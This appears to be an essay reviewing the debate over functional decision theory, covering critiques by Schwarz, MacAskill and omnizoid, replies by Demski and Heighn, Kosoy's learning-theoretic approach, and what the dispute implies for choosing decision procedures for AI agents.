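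Demski, commenting on MacAskill's post, conceded that the FDT paper should have defined fairness in a simple formal setting. He suggested single-player games drawn as trees of choices and chance events. Payoffs depend only on the path through the tree, so they cannot include a reward for following a particular theory. If one scores policies by the prior, no theory can beat UDT in these games. This makes the claim precise and true, at least for UDT, but it will not persuade critics who reject that way of scoring.

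Another defender compared thought experiments to software tests and proposed writing each one as a program that scores strategies, to see which theory passes them all. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his standards FDT fails every test in his post. He added that CDT and EDT have fully precise formulations, whereas FDT is only a sketch.

### Supposing the impossible

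FDT relies on counterpossibles, in which a function has an output it does not have, and Schwarz doubts that there is a coherent way to reason from them. Mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive an absurdity and conclude that there isn't one. But in such proofs, anything follows from a false supposition. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, an agent could prove that box B would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing, and could also prove that the box would then contain a million dollars or a round square.

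Her probabilities would also become incoherent. She would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic while making the supposition, but basic arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. She would then be certain of some premises but not of what follows from them, which the ordinary rules of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic constraints on preferences. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

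MacAskill also asks how much else the agent should imagine changing. If she imagines FDT giving different advice in one problem but cannot hold its advice in other problems fixed, she may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem. He thinks the changes would be drastic. When he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines one with radically different laws of nature, no atoms and nothing of value.

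Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose something that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem". This supposition would support one-boxing if the agent's character had helped cause the forecast. It would not obviously lead her to cooperate with a twin, since her character did not cause her twin's.

Demski agreed that the problem is serious, but thought other theories would have to face it too. He answered the worry about probabilities by pointing to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that does not require certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. He considered it substantial progress, but said it had so far yielded only a way of reasoning about hypotheticals that is closer to EDT than to FDT.

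Demski also argued that CDT needs impossible suppositions, because physics is mathematical and imagining a different act ultimately means imagining different mathematics. A reader replied that one can take a mathematical model of a physical system, change its state at some moment and calculate what happens next. Demski agreed and said he no longer endorsed the argument. Schwarz also denies that the leading versions of CDT require impossible suppositions.

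Demski made a better argument, which he credits to Yudkowsky, that CDT also takes the structure of a problem as given. CDT does not explain how an agent learns what causes what. Demski suspected that a robot playing against an exact copy of itself would more easily infer that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. But people have well-tested ways of discovering causes, and they have not agreed on how to find out which facts depend on a function's output.

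Some simplified theories avoid the problem altogether. Demski's main example is modal UDT, in which the agent is a program that uses provability logic, the logic of what a formal system can prove. The agent treats anything it can't prove false as possible, so it can consider several actions even though its code already determines which one it will take. In outline, it looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then to the second best, and so on, and acts on the first proof it finds. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the same code, the agent can prove that one-boxing leads to the million.

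Such agents have a known weakness when they can calculate what a less powerful predictor has forecast. They treat the forecast as settled and take both boxes, and the predictor can foresee this and leave box B empty. Demski also finds it a little awkward to count modal UDT as a version of FDT, because it does not use the diagrams of functions that FDT relies on. Still, modal UDT shows that a theory of this general kind can be consistent and give definite answers, at least for simple programs whose code is known.

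### The two calculators

Even with a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions, an agent would need to know what else in the world runs her algorithm. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both places, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm. MacAskill thinks that only the interpretation differs between these cases, and that one could likewise interpret a predictor's simulation as running the agent's algorithm or a different one.

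A looser definition would create the opposite problem. If a system runs an algorithm whenever someone can match its states to the algorithm's steps, many systems run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might match the agent's decision procedure, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes.

Several readers thought the calculators were an easy case because anyone who can translate between them can learn the answer on one by reading the other, just as an English speaker can learn what to expect from a simulation that outputs "une boîte". *Pragmatic FDT* turns this reply into a procedure. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She looks for translations between her own decision process and other processes, and tests them as an engineer would, by comparing code or trying many inputs. She departs from CDT only if she finds a translation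 she can use to get a better result, after allowing for the chance that it is mistaken. Nobody has found a usable translation between a person's brain and the US economy, so she can ignore the economy.

This answers MacAskill's examples but concedes much of his argument. *Pragmatic FDT* grants that the original theory relies on an undefined notion of sameness. Under the theory it proposes instead, two agents facing the same predictor may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding translations.

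### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill also argues that FDT exaggerates the difference between predictions and statistical regularities. He imagines a physical condition, S, that resembles the lesion in the smoking problem. S tends to make people one-box, and it also affects whether there is money in the opaque box. In this case FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that S affects the money through an onlooker, who examines S and fills the box if she sees that S will make the person one-box. MacAskill presumes that FDT would now recommend one-boxing, because someone is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that adding an onlooker should change the advice. One could also make her gradually less sophisticated, until she was only a link in a causal chain, and at some point FDT's advice would have to switch abruptly to two-boxing.

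In the 2023 debate, Heighn replied that subjunctive dependence is what matters, and that the onlooker creates none. omnizoid answered that she does, because she looks at the person's brain and acts on its likely output. Heighn pointed out that she looks at S, not at the brain. If she could work out the person's decision procedure from S and run it, there would be dependence, but the case would then be Newcomb's problem.

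Heighn is right about the case as MacAskill wrote it. If the person had a different decision procedure but the same S, the onlooker would see and do the same thing. FDT therefore recommends two-boxing whether or not the onlooker is there. omnizoid's argument applies to a different case, in which the onlooker examines the decision procedure itself.

The gradual version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Demski and other readers noted that sudden changes in advice are normal. If the cheaper of two hotels keeps raising its price by a penny, someone choosing on price will eventually switch to the other. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent one-boxes if doing so raises the probability of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point. FDT's advice can therefore flip at that threshold even if the prediction's dependence on her choice increases smoothly. But to apply the threshold, she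 has to know how strong that dependence is, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to measure it.

The same gap affects MacAskill's example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box. He argues that FDT would recommend two-boxing here, and he counts this against the theory because one-boxing was meant to be its great attraction. Several readers thought two-boxing was obviously right, because an English person who one-boxes gets nothing. Demski was more cautious. He described a Scot who two-boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If her decision procedure gave a different output, those of the other Scots who read the tale might too, which would slightly change the national tendency that the predictor relies on.

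### Dependence as correlation

omnizoid's 2026 post asks how FDT could ever measure dependence between two algorithms that are similar but not identical. If his own algorithm had a different output, would his brother's? He thinks there is no answer, and that FDT is therefore silent even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

An obvious repair is to compare what the agent would expect to receive if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes with what she would expect if she learned that it two-boxes. But this turns FDT into what omnizoid calls updateless EDT, which relies on correlations as EDT does but assesses the agent's response without first taking account of what she has observed. The repaired theory would recommend one-boxing even if the predictor merely checked for a gene that correlates with two-boxing. It would also recommend not smoking in the lesion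 problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT for giving that answer.

A defender of FDT could try counting only correlations with other algorithms, since a lesion is not an algorithm. omnizoid replies with a case in which an algorithm checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. The theory would again tell her not to smoke. He concludes that FDT needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are related that does not depend on how often their outputs agree, and he can't see what else it could depend on. Demski's experience with logical induction gives this some support, since that method also led towards EDT. A defender could accept updateless EDT, which one commenter regarded as essentially Wei Dai's UDT, but would then have to give up FDT's simple answer to the lesion problem.

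The Effective Altruism Forum version of omnizoid's post includes another argument. One predictor checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. Another simulates people with the same accuracy and errs in exactly the cases where the gene doesn't match the choice. The two predictors therefore always agree, yet omnizoid says FDT recommends two-boxing with the first and one-boxing with the second. He thinks the method of prediction can't matter if the forecasts are always the same.

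Commenters replied that FDT recommends two-boxing with both methods. Someone who has the gene but one-boxes is one of the exceptions, so the simulation must wrongly forecast that she will two-box. Its forecast depends on her gene, not her choice. The reply is correct if the two methods would agree whatever she did. If they have only happened to agree so far, her choice could still affect the simulation, and an FDT agent would have a reason to treat the two methods differently.

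Another commenter showed how an agent might establish dependence without statistics. Two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Their programming languages are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. The first program supposes that it cooperates and considers the steps that led to that decision. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout gives equally valid steps for a program in the other room, and translating between the languages never changes what a program does. So the two programs either both cooperate or both defect. This argument works well for exact copies and translations, but it does not help with omnizoid's brother, whose reasoning resembles his without matching it step by step.

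## What the dispute meant for research on AI agents

Someone who builds an AI agent has to choose the procedure it will use for all its later decisions. omnizoid could set aside the question of what type of agent to be because he was asking which act is wise for a person who already exists, but a designer has to answer it. Heighn pressed this point against MacAskill in 2021, writing that FDT's purpose is to get an agent the most utility over its lifetime. Heighn thought this was clearly what one wants from a decision theory in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. If philosophers had devised CDT and EDT for some other purpose, that was no objection to FDT.

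### Which theory an agent would install

An agent that can rewrite itself or build other agents must choose which decision theory to install, just as a designer does. This gives practical weight to Demski's argument, in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that CDT and EDT agents would often install FDT and that FDT agents would keep it.

Suppose a CDT agent is programming a robot that will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and the predictor will examine the robot tonight. The program will affect the forecast, so the CDT agent builds a robot that one-boxes. But if the predictor made the forecast yesterday, by studying the programmer, the program cannot affect it, and the CDT agent builds a robot that two-boxes. The CDT agent therefore installs a procedure slightly different from FDT, sometimes called "Son-of-CDT", that takes account only of forecasts made after its installation.

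FDT agents may not always keep their theory either. One LessWrong writer described two identical agents who play a prisoner's dilemma, one as a guard and the other as an inmate. In the 2017 paper's equations, each agent considers changing her procedure's output only for her own situation, so she treats the other's choice as independent of hers and defects. Both would do better with a policy of cooperating in either role, and an FDT agent who foresaw the game would want to switch to that policy. Readers found a simple repair in a footnote on the authors' preferred version of FDT, in which agents choose whole policies.

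Wei Dai raised a harder case in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a post he published during the 2023 debate. Random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma in a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. Suppose that 99% are UDT agents and that, as in the twin case, each player gets $1,000,000 if the other cooperates and an extra $1,000 for defecting. The UDT agents cooperate and average $990,000. The CDT agents defect and average $991,000, so they have no reason to install UDT.

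One commenter replied that any small group could exploit a cooperative majority in this way, including a few UDT agents who knew they were in the minority. But a few UDT agents among many CDT agents gain nothing. Demski's argument is strongest when other agents can tell which procedure an agent runs. A designer has less reason to choose FDT if she expects her machine to work among cooperators who cannot tell which procedure it runs.

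### What the critics would build

Schwarz also thinks the best agent to build depends on its environment. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that an engineer who wants her agent to get the most utility over its lifetime would be unwise to build an FDT agent if someone were waiting to punish it. For a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. A desire for revenge would protect it from blackmail. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

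Schwarz's agent and an FDT agent would both cooperate with a twin, but they would treat strangers differently. Suppose Schwarz's agent, which follows CDT, values the other player's money as much as its own and knows that an unrelated stranger will defect. With the payoffs above, cooperating yields a combined $1,001,000 and defecting yields $2,000, so the agent cooperates and gets nothing itself. An FDT agent defects, because the stranger's choice does not depend on its own. Whether the CDT agent's cooperation is a fault in Schwarz's design depends on whether the designer also cares about the stranger. A designer who wants the machine to serve one client would be giving it goals that the client does not share.

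Newcomb-like situations may also be more common for software than for people, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it will do. One reader of the 2023 debate saw little use in building FDT into an AI except where many copies of the AI were likely to interact.

MacAskill objects to choosing CDT, EDT or FDT as a machine's decision procedure. He compares the theories to the rule that checkmate wins a game of chess. The rule determines who has won, but a player needs other advice to win, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill says he doesn't run any of the theories himself and is glad not to, because working through every possible act and state of the world would take years. He expects the best procedure for an AI to be "far messier" than any of the three, and to depend on facts about the world and on the machine's computing resources.

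Heighn answered MacAskill's point about computing power by saying that a designer would then need an approximation to FDT, and did not see how this undermined the theory. That is a fair reply, but it does not answer MacAskill's other point, that the best procedure varies with the environment, unless one restricts the claim to fair problems. Even a LessWrong commenter who favours theories of this family thought it would probably be dangerous to tell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to follow exactly FDT, and preferred to explain to it what a good decision theory should achieve.

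omnizoid accepts that there are interesting questions about how to program an AI, but says that decision theory is about which choices are rational. People who care only about the programming, he wrote in 2026, should not present their answer as better than the theories philosophers endorse. A reader of his 2023 post had already asked him to drop the word "rational" and say what he was trying to accomplish, since a theory that made people better off was the clear winner. A designer can give up the word at no cost. But Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT a theory of rational choice, and its usefulness to a designer would not by itself establish that.

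Wei Dai's worry about indexical values is less of a problem for functional decision theory as a theory for machines than as one for people. He thinks it makes no sense to give an AI such values, so this difficulty with Bomb largely disappears for AI designers.

### Agents that have to learn

The most technical response to omnizoid's call for a debate came from Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher. She told him that her position could probably be approximated as full agreement with FDT, though she had a more rigorous theory of her own. She thought the usual way of comparing decision theories left out learning. Philosophers give the agent a finished model of the problem and ask what it should do. CDT requires a model of causes, and FDT requires one that also includes logical dependence. Kosoy objected that nobody had asked whether an agent could learn such models.

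The simplest way to let an agent learn is to repeat the problem. Kosoy pointed out that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learner, a program that comes to favour the actions that have earned the most reward, ends up one-boxing in a repeated Newcomb's problem. It can learn to do this from the rewards alone, without a theory of subjunctive dependence.

The result depends on the predictor foreseeing each choice, including those the learner makes at random to experiment. Suppose instead that the predictor knows only that the learner one-boxes in 90% of rounds, and so fills box B in a random 90% of rounds. One-boxing then averages $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. The learner therefore drifts towards two-boxing, as CDT recommends, and ends up earning little because the predictor fills the box less and less often.

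Reinforcement learners also fail at counterfactual mugging, which has the same structure as Vaniver's coin bet. The predictor pays out after heads only if the agent would have paid her $1 after tails. After tails, a learner loses a dollar if it pays and nothing if it refuses. The reward for being willing to pay comes in other rounds, after heads, when the learner has no decision to make. The learner therefore learns to refuse, and the predictor stops rewarding it.

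Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, began with a more general problem. As she told the podcast AXRP (2021), most theoretical work on reinforcement learning assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly, but the real world is too complex for that. A predictor who models the agent makes this worse, because the agent would need a complete model of someone who is modelling it. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she explains that her agents use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agents choose the policy whose expected value is highest in the worst case, as if an adversary picked the distribution.

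According to Kosoy, such agents learn to earn what FDT agents would earn in repeated problems that meet a condition she calls pseudocausality. The condition excludes Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem if the predictor is perfect, but allows it if the predictor sometimes errs. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would take both boxes never sees both full, so it never has the experience that would teach it to take only one.

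A reader asked why Kosoy concentrated on repeated games, when much of FDT's appeal was that it one-boxes and cooperates even in a single round. She replied that an agent might learn from thought experiments as well as from events, so a problem it met only once could still be part of a series. This would matter in Bomb, where the agent faces the boxes only once and, if it burns to death, cannot learn from the result. Kosoy acknowledged that learning theory has trouble with irreversible harm and that her account of single encounters was unfinished.

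Her answer therefore does not settle whether Heighn or omnizoid is right about the bomb. But it does give designers a class of problems, missing from the debate, in which they can ask whether a machine would come to act as FDT recommends without anyone building the theory into it.

### The appeal to expert opinion

omnizoid also relied on what academics think. In September 2023 he wrote that he did not know a single academic decision theorist who accepted FDT, and that people who knew the field met it with "derision and laughter". Heighn asked for evidence. In 2026 omnizoid first put the number of adopters at one, then corrected it to zero on learning that Ben Levinstein, who wrote the 2020 journal article with Soares, did not accept the theory. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers one more candidate, since its author claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision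 theorist and asks omnizoid to count him. But he defends a revised theory that follows CDT by default.

The closest thing to systematic evidence is a survey that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, ran in late 2020, though it covered Newcomb's problem rather than FDT. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered favoured one box, 39% favoured two, and 31% gave another answer. But among 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post that breaks down the figures.

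Most specialists in the survey rejected the answer FDT gives in its best-known case. Those who chose one-boxing did not necessarily accept FDT, since EDT also recommends it. The survey supports omnizoid's broad claim that FDT has little academic support, though it cannot show that FDT has no academic supporters.

Unfamiliarity with the idea is not a good explanation for philosophers' rejection of functional decision theory. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had overlooked similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. But expert opinion is weaker evidence about which AI agents to build than about which acts are rational, because most of these philosophers were answering the second question.

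### Commitments and games

Two LessWrong posts of July 2026 tried to keep FDT's advice while giving up some of its claims about rationality. *Pragmatic FDT*, posted on 3 July, treats some predictors as players in a game and recasts Bomb as a ransomware attack. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but he loses money if the company refuses, so he first predicts what it will do. He usually leaves a company alone if it is known to refuse. If he wrongly predicts that such a company will pay, it loses its data, just as the agent in Bomb burns. On this view, the loss is an occasional result of a policy that usually works well, and the definition of "rational" does not determine whether to judge the policy or the single unlucky case.

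The comparison makes refusal easier to understand, but it adds a motive that MacAskill's long-dead predictor lacks. Game theorists also disagree about whether a player should carry out a threat or promise when doing so can only hurt her, so the same dispute arises in the game.

The post also connects FDT to research on programs that can read each other's source code, including work from 2014 on programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will. The author is wrong to say that none of the researchers he cites follows FDT, since Yudkowsky co-wrote the 2014 paper. Still, designers can use this research to study cooperation between machines without first settling what rationality requires.

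In the second post, of 8 July, the author renames the subject "commitment theory" and invites readers to commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Someone who has made this commitment pays Parfit's driver and takes Left in Bomb, but may still call these acts irrational. Critics could accept most of this, because they already agree that binding oneself can be useful. An AI designer could make the commitment for a machine before anyone predicts what the machine will do. She would still need to know which other systems' behaviour depends on the machine's decision procedure, and the author leaves that problem to decision theory.

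### Effects on research

There is no sign that the dispute changed any research programme, including MIRI's. Kosoy was working on infra-Bayesianism at least two years before omnizoid's call for a debate, and *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* links to calls for people to join her work in February 2025 and January 2026. When Wei Dai published his doubts in September 2023, the researcher Martín Soto replied that he and Demski had already spent some months trying to formalise a version of UDT for agents that are uncertain about logic.

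Wei Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress. He suggested that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of work as a source of new puzzles. He later thought the criticism was probably unfair, since he did not recall objecting when MIRI sent him drafts of the paper.

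His list of open problems included the commitment race, in which each agent tries to bind itself before the others do and may commit too hastily. He also asked how humans, who cannot read their own source code, should reason about whether their choices depend on the same procedure as someone else's. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any problem on the list, and he was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.
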